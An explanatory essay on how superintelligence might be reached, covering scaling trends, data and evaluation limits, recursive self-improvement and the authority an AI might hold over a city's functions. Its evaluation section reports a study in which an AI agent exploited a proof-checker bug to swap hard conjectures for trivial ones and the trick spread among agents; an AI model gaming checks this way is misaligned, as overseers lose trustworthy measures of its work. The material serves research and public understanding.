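# Paths to superintelligence and the part a superintelligent system might play in running society

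## What superintelligence is, and what managing a society involves

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence, or a large number of them working together, that outperforms even big groups of human experts at almost every kind of task. Nobody has built one yet by that standard, though several of the largest AI companies intend to. Writers disagree about how such a system could come about, how quickly, and how much of human activity it would cover. They also disagree about what would then happen to the work of managing a society, such as distributing money and water, writing laws, judging disputes and keeping the peace. Much of the disagreement on both points arises because writers use the same words to mean different things.

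### Human level, and beyond it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a nearer milestone than superintelligence. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. There has never been an agreed test for AGI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave no definition or threshold when he announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that no generally accepted test exists.

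In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI modestly, as a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already beat people at many tasks while failing at others, they expect the first AGI to be well above the median on some tasks. Burnell and colleagues instead propose a comparison with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, tested on ten faculties that include memory, reasoning and social cognition. They treat a score below the median on any one faculty as a significant weakness. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The choice of definition affects when someone may declare AGI, but changes little about what comes after it.

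Genewein and colleagues deliberately set a high bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably do better, on virtually any problem, than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on that problem alone, and it must take perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts, roughly a whole research field or a large corporation, have the technology and textbooks of 2010. If there were 20,000 of them, the system would have to outdo 200,000 person-years of skilled work in about a year. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because, if they could use any tool they managed to invent, they might build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem, and then nothing could ever count as exceeding human performance. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify because it excels in only one domain.

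They also considered a stricter test, under which superintelligence begins once a large group of people can add nothing to the system's results. They set it aside, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer decide which results are worth having. People might still decide that even if they had no thinking left to contribute.

Behind these informal thresholds stands a formal measure that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It gives an agent π the score

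Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where μ runs over every environment and task that a computer could in principle simulate, V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so that simpler environments weigh more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is uncomputable. It is useful all the same as a picture of intelligence as a continuous quantity, with no natural stopping point at the human level and with a theoretical maximum, an agent called AIXI that real computers can only approximate. An obvious objection, which Genewein and colleagues raise themselves, is that an average over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to what is useful in this one.

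The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, instead classified superintelligence by how a mind might exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world seems slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do tasks that are beyond other animals.

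The forms suit different jobs. A mind running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Companies and governments are already collective intelligences of a sort, and the guide notes that they act much more slowly than their members. A shop assistant can stop a thief at once, but the firm may have taken months or years to decide that an assistant should be there. Bostrom thought that any of the forms could eventually build the others, so all of them could achieve the same things in the long run. The DeepMind definition draws on all the forms, since it requires better and faster results than a group can get and allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of running copies.

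### What extra computing power buys

More computing power makes an AI system itself better, which Genewein and colleagues attribute to its makers having its complete program. A faster computer, by contrast, loads a surgeon's records sooner but doesn't change her reading speed, her memory or the years it took to train her.

Operators can copy a trained AI, including its memory, because they have its program. They can start thousands of copies when demand rises and stop them later without losing anything, whereas a second surgeon takes as long to educate as the first. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic had its model Claude Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days, and they produced a working prototype of an operating system. More hardware also lets each copy think faster or follow more lines of thought at once.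 By Bostrom's figures, electronic components can run ten million times faster than neurons and signal to one another about two million times faster. Adding hardware increases memory too, and today's language models take in several books in seconds.

The least familiar advantage is shared experience. When copies are sufficiently alike, they can pool the numerical adjustments that learning makes inside them, so all of them gain what one has learned. People have to pass on the same lesson through speech or print, which carry less information. But a record of what another agent did is sometimes not enough to learn from, because it may not show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

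Brains keep some advantages over digital computers. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that humans benefit from the narrow channel of speech, because creatures that can exchange very little information have to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other. A machine without that limit might never need such models, and so might never learn to make them. Training on human writing seems to have passed on some of our abstractions to machines, but it is unclear whether it has passed on enough.

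It is also uncertain whether a collective gains much from extra members. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported an unpublished count in which significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists probably grew. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, arguing that a scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. Someone who had worked on graphene, the one-atom-thick form of carbon, replied that the easy experiments had already been done and that each new one in the field had been far harder than the last. The count is informal and proves little by itself. If the first explanation is right, machine copies that share memories might avoid the problem, but if the problems themselves get harder, they would get harder for machines too.

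Some limits would apply to any mind. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and erasing information takes energy. Experiments on living bodies, economies or societies have to run in real time unless someone can simulate the subject precisely enough, and building takes time no matter who designs the plans. Instruments have finite precision and leave most of the world unmeasured. Computational complexity is another limit, because for many planning and scheduling problems, every known method that guarantees the best answer becomes hopelessly slow as the problem grows. This limit is often less severe in practice, since it concerns the worst case and approximate answers tend to do well.

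Genewein and colleagues admit that such a list is not enough to determine whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate, for example. For governing a society, the limits on information and on real-time trials probably matter most, because extra computing power does the least to ease them.

### How fast, and across how much

Writers on AI call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". Before the term was in use, the British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this passage would be quick, in an essay published as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can,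 leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, though that doesn't refute his argument. The argument also assumes, without Good having addressed it, that each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems grow harder.

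Even if Good was right about the explosion, its speed would not tell us which abilities would improve. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes a system's level of intelligence from its generality: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Takeoff has the same two dimensions. A leap confined to mathematics and AI research might take months and leave farms, courts and hospitals running much as before, while a change that reached every activity might take decades.

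A takeoff can be fast without being broad, partly because physical equipment takes longer to build than software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, while bringing a new chip design into production takes many months and building a chip factory takes years. Progress could therefore be very fast where it needs only better software, and slow where it needs construction and machinery. After a fast, narrow takeoff, a city would have a brilliant AI adviser but would still rely on people for physical work such as plumbing. A slow, broad takeoff would give the city time to adapt, and might eventually leave far more of its daily work to machines. A fast, broad one would give its institutions the least time to adjust.

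### The work of running a society

Managing a society involves a set of tasks, here called coordination functions. Many bodies share them, including some that are not governments.

Managing a society involves allocating resources. A hospital does this when it decides which patient gets the next free operating theatre, and a market does it with bread, through the price. It also involves making rules, such as the speed limit a council sets outside a school, and judging disputes, as a small-claims court does when a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit. Another task is enforcement, as when a bailiff calls on a landlord who has lost and still won't pay. Defence includes the coastguard's patrols and, these days, the work of engineers who keep intruders out of the electricity grid's computers.

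Intelligence helps with some of these functions more than others. Once people agree on what they want, allocation is largely a matter of information and calculation, and a system that outperforms 20,000 experts should be very good at it. Setting a speed limit is harder. A lower limit saves some lives but makes every driver's trip longer, and even with better forecasts of both effects, the town would still have to decide how to weigh them. A court needs the loser to put up with the result, even when the ruling is correct. Enforcement and defence require force, and whoever commands that force can override everyone who performs the other functions. Some writers therefore treat final control over force as a separate layer from day-to-day policy.

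This also complicates the definition of superintelligence. A system can outperform experts at a task only if there is some measure of performance. We can measure how well a system maintains water pressure, but there is no measure of how fairly it divides an inheritance between two estranged sisters, or at least none that both would accept.

### Four degrees of authority

A system's capability is separate from its authority. A superintelligence might only give advice, while traffic lights, which have little or no intelligence, control who crosses first. An earlier DeepMind framework, Levels of AGI, makes a related distinction by grading a system's autonomy separately from its performance and breadth, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains. Autonomy concerns how much a system does without supervision, whereas authority concerns whose decision stands when people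 and the machine disagree.

An AI could hold one of four degrees of authority. In managing a city's water supply during a dry summer, for example, it could advise officials, carry out their decisions, make decisions that can be appealed, or make final decisions.

An advisory AI forecasts that the reservoir will run low by August and recommends a ban on watering gardens. The council reads the forecast and decides for itself, and may well do nothing.

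One role for an AI is to carry out instructions. In a water supply, for example, the council decides how much water each district gets, at what pressure and at what price. The AI then opens valves, runs pumps, doses chlorine and sends out repair crews to carry out those decisions.

An AI whose decisions can be appealed chooses which districts go short of water and at what hours. Its order takes effect unless somebody objects. A dialysis clinic that cannot manage on four hours of water a day can appeal to a panel of people, who can overturn the order.

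If an AI has final authority, the clinic can still complain, and the system may change its decision. But no panel, council or court can overrule it, and nobody can take away its control of the valves.

In practice, these degrees of authority are hard to separate. If a duty manager approves three hundred recommendations in a shift, with no time to check any of them, the AI is making the decisions even though it is officially an adviser. An appeal is worth little if the panel cannot follow the AI's reasoning, or if it meets after the tanks have run dry. Asking who could reverse a system's decision in time is a better way to classify it than reading its terms of reference. A city can also give an AI different degrees of authority over different tasks. It might let the AI balance the pumps with no appeal, but only take its advice on the price.

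### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is now far beyond human experts in some fields but still short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture bearing on the distribution of prime numbers, and the communities around the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof, as Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that had no fully autonomous cars and no robot to match an eight-year-old. Others replied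 that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), but that may soon change. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, said in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who also expects it soon, urged his own industry in November not to accept a "handover" of society to AI, as Giella reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026).

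## The routes by which superintelligence could be reached

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling, by training larger models on more data with more computing power. They could discover new methods of building AI. Many AI agents of roughly human ability could work together, as people do in firms and markets, and achieve more than any human organisation. AI systems could also take over AI research, so that each generation helps build a better one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

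Developers can pursue several routes at once, and progress on one tends to help the others. Extra computing power lets a company train bigger models, run more agents and test more research ideas. A method that learns from less data makes every training run more productive. Effort also shifts between routes, and Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to look harder for new methods if scaling reaches a limit.

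Scaling and new methods both start from the way developers build models today. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer trains a very large neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of mostly human writing. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the network attempts problems and receives a reward when it does well. The developer then freezes the network and releases it, and users can have it use more or less computation on "thinking" before it answers.

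### Scaling

Scaling is the only one of the four routes with a record long enough to extrapolate. Forecasters usually extrapolate effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that cutting the computation needed to reach a given ability to a third has the same effect as tripling computing power.

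Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for one decade, and over the same decade better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a fixed result to about a third each year. Together they give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to ten. At ten times a year, effective compute grows 100,000-fold in five years and ten-billion-fold in ten. For every copy of a model that a company can run now, it could then run more copies than there are people on Earth.

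Spending can't grow at that rate forever. If it stopped growing, they estimate that better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given AI task by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Their examples include the 2026 AI runs that tackled the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, and a long-open conjecture on quantum computing. Work of that kind would become cheap even if models never became more capable.

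The inputs to this multiplication are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) agrees on the rate of chip improvement, 1.49 times a year. But it finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5 times a year since 2024, including the improvement in chips. Compute for the largest training runs has grown faster, at five times a year since 2020, because companies have put more money into each run. If better algorithms contribute another factor of three a year, effective compute would be growing about 7.5 times a year for the industry as a whole and about 15 times for the largest runs.

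Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, gives about sixfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues report. The Epoch AI essay offers a guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60, though for the easier task of matching an ability that someone else's model already has.

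| Assumption | Growth per year | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues' rounded estimate | 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Same, but spending stops growing | 4 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| All AI chips sold, algorithms at 3 | 7.5 | 24,000 | 560 million |
| Rounded estimate's inputs, but algorithms at 6 | 22.5 | 5.8 million | 33 trillion |

Multiplying the three trends also assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. The Epoch AI essay describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. With 10^15 operations of training, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With thirty times as much training, it was 26 times as efficient. Some of what look like new ideas may therefore be a few old ones producing larger gains as training runs grow, and those gains would slow if spending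 did. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed evidence to the contrary in December 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. He still thinks computing power may be the most important resource in AI research, since experiments and the production of training data use so much of it.

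### From computing power to ability

Ten times the compute doesn't make a model ten times as able, and it isn't obvious what "ten times as able" would mean. What researchers can measure precisely is pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In 2020 Kaplan and several colleagues found that the loss L of language models falls as a power of the compute C:

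L ∝ C^(−0.05)

By that formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and ten billion times the compute lowers it by about two thirds. The loss can't keep falling like that indefinitely, because part of any text is unpredictable. This sets a floor, but its level is unknown, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers one of the measure's weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*. Near the floor, he expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence.

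Small reductions in a language model's loss have already come with large gains in ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the losses of the company's models on a fixed set of text. At about 0.99 a model could hold a fluent conversation, at about 0.91 it could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and below 0.8 it became formidable at mathematics and computer security. Nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

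Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores lower on Anthropic's combined index of ability (137 against 149). Mowshowitz concludes from the same curve, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and reasoning. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but growth in overall ability scores has not sped up nearly as much.

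If every tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points to a model's ability score, exponential growth in compute would raise the score in a straight line over time. Epoch AI's index of ability has looked linear since September 2024, rising about 14 points a year. But the scale is arbitrary, so a 14-point gap might be the difference between two versions of a writing assistant or between an assistant and a scientist.

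Compute may not be enough for a more general reason. Much of intelligence resembles search, for explanations that fit the facts or plans that work. A faster computer can search more, but no computer can search all of chess. Strong chess programs win because they have learned which moves are worth examining, and most of their improvement has come from searching better. Genewein and colleagues conclude that scaling alone would reach superintelligence in theory, but that in practice improving single models will also require new ideas. They add that even if single models stalled near human level, a company could run millions of fast copies, which might amount to superintelligence as a group.

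### New methods

Current models lack several things that people have. After six months, a new employee knows the customers, the filing system and the boss's temperament, but a model that has finished training knows only what its training contained and what someone gives it, such as notes or search results. Researchers want models to keep learning as they work, which is called continual learning, but a neural network can overwrite what it knew when it learns something new. Models also need far more examples than people do. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, orders of magnitude less practice than the driverless-car company Waymo needed. Models may also be poor at forming concepts directly from experience, since most of their concepts come ready-made from human writing.

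Large research teams are working on the first two problems, mostly by adding to the current approach. Genewein and colleagues expect even AGI to require some additions of this kind. A paradigm change would go further, perhaps by replacing the transformer, training models through trial and error from the start, or running them on hardware that works more like neurons.

Nobody can predict when a discovery of that kind will happen. Forecasters have no yearly data to extrapolate from, and researchers tend to look seriously for a replacement only once the existing method has stopped improving. Even a fairly modest change can make a forecast wrong. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that they brought a one-off jump in ability, followed by progress two to three times faster than that of other models. Anyone who had extended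 the 2023 trend would have missed both. Developers changed several other things in the same few months, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

Some researchers expect AI itself to find the missing methods. Pachocki observes that simple ideas in deep learning have sometimes gone unnoticed for years, and thinks AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects more efficient learning to come quickly, since human brains show that it is possible. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, told Transformer that automated researchers will probably be worst at inventing paradigms. Davidson's argument is good evidence that a more efficient method exists, but weak evidence of how long it will take to find.

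Developers might also reach superintelligence without a new paradigm. AIXI, the theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent, is largely an ideal predictor combined with a planner, and pretraining can be seen as a crude approximation of that predictor. On this view, improving prediction and adding better planning might be enough. Genewein and colleagues know of no theoretical barrier to this, though they call the arguments incomplete.

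### The data wall

Models have grown faster than the supply of new human writing worth training them on, and by one estimate, high-quality text will run out within this decade. Training on audio and video delays the shortage but doesn't prevent it. When a model is trained on its own unfiltered output, its performance stalls or gets worse after several rounds.

The main remedy is to have a model produce better work than usual and then train it on that work. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this with board games by playing against itself, using search to find better moves than its neural network first suggested, and training the network on the results. It mastered chess in four hours. A language model can do something similar in mathematics by attempting thousands of problems and keeping only the solutions that pass a check. Companies also build virtual environments in which models practise tasks for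 rewards. They spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some guesses, use a fifth of their computing power to generate more of their own.

This works best where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for much valuable work. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the supply of expertise limits production. For example, an environment that teaches a model to resist attacks needs skilled attackers to design it, and their number is limited. Reed makes a similar point about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and talked through the job, developers would need months of recordings and their first attempt would fail. Davidson replies that an AI that had mastered many digital skills would have learned how to learn, and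 would need only a small sample from each new field. If he is wrong, AI will gain abilities one field at a time, only as fast as people can supply the examples.

### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, suspects that models trained on human writing can't get beyond human concepts. They may remember all of these concepts and combine them faster than any person, but never invent a new one. It seems very unlikely that a modern model trained on as much text as today's models receive, all of it written before Newton, would arrive at general relativity, because it would have no calculus or theory of gravity to start from.

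Lerchner's reasoning depends on the contested claim that only a being with experiences can connect symbols to the physical world. The thought experiment is persuasive even without that claim, but it proves less than it seems to, because no single person got from pre-Newtonian science to relativity either. That took generations with instruments, and a fair test would give the machine instruments and successors too.

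The mathematics of 2026 is some evidence against the barrier, since proofs of famous conjectures usually require constructions nobody had thought of. It isn't conclusive, because human mathematicians had already posed the problems in their own terms, and a proof doesn't require observing nature. A better test would be a useful new concept drawn from raw measurements, as "force" once was.

The proposed remedy is to let AI systems learn from sensors and from acting in the world, forming ideas and testing them against what happens. Progress would then depend partly on how fast real experiments can be run. Groups of agents might also become superintelligent through numbers and speed, even if no single agent crosses the barrier.

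### The evaluation problem

Training a model requires scoring its work, which is difficult when the work is better than anything people can produce. Comparing it with human answers no longer helps, and expert judges are too slow even when they can follow it. Models already reach top scores on new tests almost as fast as researchers write them.

A flawed score also does damage, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, and Kaplan warns that a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase points instead of doing the task. Groups of agents can make this worse. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a difficult problem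 for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents refused to use it, denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

Developers could automate the tests, for example by having one AI set problems for another or by having systems compete in zero-sum contests. They could also reward progress on open-ended work such as science. A scientific discovery is much harder to fake than a test score, but it may take years to recognise, which makes it a slow and noisy signal to train on. Paglieri and colleagues suggest giving whistleblowers the power to punish cheats or call in a human. That might catch a known kind of cheating, but it wouldn't measure how good an honest superhuman answer was.

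### Starting from human brains

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considered four routes that don't begin with machine learning. One is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation that correctly predicted which neurons help to control feeding. A year later the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing some 200,000 cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of that sample. A wiring map alone isn't enough for emulation, because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning. Researchers have had the wiring of a worm with 302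 neurons since 1986, but decades later they still could not reproduce all of its behaviour.

Parents could use genetic selection to have more intelligent children. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos might add up to about 11 IQ points if scientists could predict intelligence well from genes, which they can't yet do. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points using the genetic scores then available. Companies now sell this kind of embryo screening, and by 2024 one of them, Heliospect Genomics, was advertising a gain of more than six points. Editing many genes at once could in principle raise intelligence much more, but nobody knows how to do it safely in an embryo.

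Brain-computer interfaces have advanced further as medicine than as a way to enhance intelligence. Neuralink's first patient received an implant in January 2024, and twelve people had one by September 2025. These devices let paralysed people move a cursor or type by thought. In 2023 a team at Stanford turned one woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, a remarkable result for her but less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. Bostrom doubted that healthy people would gain much from an implant, since our eyes already take in information faster than we can think about it and we can use tools such as search engines without surgery.

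Organising groups of people better is the oldest route to superintelligence and the only one in everyday use. Wikipedia, online scientific collaboration and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have helped groups pool what their members know. Bostrom expected such gains to be gradual, and they have been. Some of the largest recent gains have come from adding AI to the group, as when Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis.

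Most forecasters now expect AI to be the first route to reach superintelligence, mainly because its generations are so short. An embryo selected in 2026 would be starting a research career around 2050, while developers can train a new leading model within a few months. AI has also attracted far more money than the alternatives, and building it doesn't require understanding the brain. The biological routes may still matter later, perhaps with AI's help. Researchers have already used machine learning to trace neurons when mapping fly and mouse brains.

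## The view that automated AI research will cause a sudden leap

Some people who expect superintelligence think AI will go from matching good human researchers to far exceeding them in a few months, or a year at most. They expect this to happen through the fourth route, recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that an AI researcher's job is easier to automate than most. A researcher reads papers, has an idea, writes code to test it and interprets the result, none of which requires a robot or wet laboratory. Many of the past decade's biggest advances were also quite simple, and one amounted to fixing a mistake in earlier work. He suggests that AI could therefore take over its own development while people still do other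 jobs, such as hairdressing.

### The loop

The process starts when a company trains a model that can do everything its human researchers do, and runs many copies of it on chips it already owns. The copies look for ways to get more out of those chips, such as a training method that needs half the computation. Once they find one, the same chips can run more copies, or smarter ones, which then look for the next improvement. None of this requires new chips or factories. If each improvement comes sooner than the last, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

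Aschenbrenner estimates that a leading company could soon run enough AI systems to do the work of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred people it had before. He expects progress to speed up by less than the millionfold increase in effort, mainly because the systems would have to share limited computing power for experiments. But he finds it hard to believe that they couldn't make progress ten times faster. At that rate, a decade of improvements to algorithms, a gain in efficiency of about 100,000 times, would take one year.

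Bostrom expressed the underlying question as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* explains that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by length. Slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. Optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving a system, should grow rapidly once the system does most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom also gave reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might be low. One was that a new human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet. A commenter in the same reading group objected that developers would have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. The commenter was right about reading, since today's models take in much of the internet before they can do any job.

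In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the extra intelligence a mind gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. Some of his evidence comes from human evolution. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would have kept enlarging them only if the extra tissue was worth the energy. Yudkowsky reads the long growth of our ancestors' brains as a sign that the value of extra tissue was rising, presumably because the wiring had improved. This is some evidence against a steep barrier between ape and human intelligence, but much weaker evidence about intelligence above the human level, which no brain has reached. Yudkowsky asked everyone in the argument to write down the returns they expected, so that some of these predictions could later be proved wrong.

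### Returns to research

Recent writers measure the returns to software research with a single number, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many equally good copies of an AI system, or a smaller number of better copies whose total work is worth as much. If a field has used 1,000 person-years of research, and another 1,000 would double its efficiency twice, then r is 2.

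Write S for software efficiency and E for all the research effort so far. By definition S grows as E^r, so doubling S means multiplying E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But when AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the workforce grows in proportion to S, so each doubling also has twice the workforce of the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

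time for the next doubling / time for this one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
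|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 435 days | 4.4 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 188 days | 275 days |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.3 days | 99 days | 102 days |

When r is 1.2, the first doubling takes 30 days, the second 26.7, the third 23.8 and so on, and even infinitely many doublings would take only 275 days in total. In theory, software would become infinitely efficient by day 275, which mathematicians call a singularity. If r were 2, this would happen by day 102.

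Progress would run into real limits long before then. In the case where r is 2, the fiftieth doubling would take about a tenth of a second, and nobody could train or test anything in that time. Software would also have become a quadrillion times as efficient, and expert thinking must require some minimum amount of computation. As Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, no program running on a pocket calculator will ever match a top expert. They therefore assume that r falls steadily as software improves, until it reaches zero at the limit.

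### Forethought's estimate

To estimate r, Davidson and Houlden begin with an analysis by Epoch AI of image-recognition software, whose efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and to 4 to include improvements that developers make after training. Then they lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments stops growing in their scenario, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to design new methods for. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because people will already have made the easy discoveries by then.

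They treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible, with about a 60 per cent chance that r starts above 1. A median well above 1.2, or one below 1, would be easy to defend because the estimate depends so much on the adjustments. Aschenbrenner's rough calculation implies an r of 2, because algorithms became about 100 times as efficient in four years while a leading company's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. But researchers also got much bigger computers over those years, so his figure is probably too high if the stock of chips is fixed.

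The loop would also speed up more gently than the simple formula implies. Twice as many researchers don't make progress twice as fast, since some duplicate each other's work and all of them need computing power for experiments. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumption, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only about 23 per cent. Each doubling then takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, which for an r of 1.2 is 0.97 times as long, not 0.89. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1.

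Their simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that software would at first improve about eight times as fast as it does now, with a range from two to 32 times. Software efficiency now doubles every three months or so, and would then double every 11 days. With every quantity set at its median, the model produces about 26 doublings in the first year, compared with four at the recent pace. Each doubling is faster than the last only for the first seven or so, which take about two and a half months. Progress then slows as the limits take effect, though it stays fast for the rest of the year.

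Davidson and Houlden then repeatedly draw each quantity at random from its range. In about 60 per cent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in about 20 per cent at least ten years do. In about 40 per cent, three years of progress fit into four months. AI took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless AI discovers a new paradigm.

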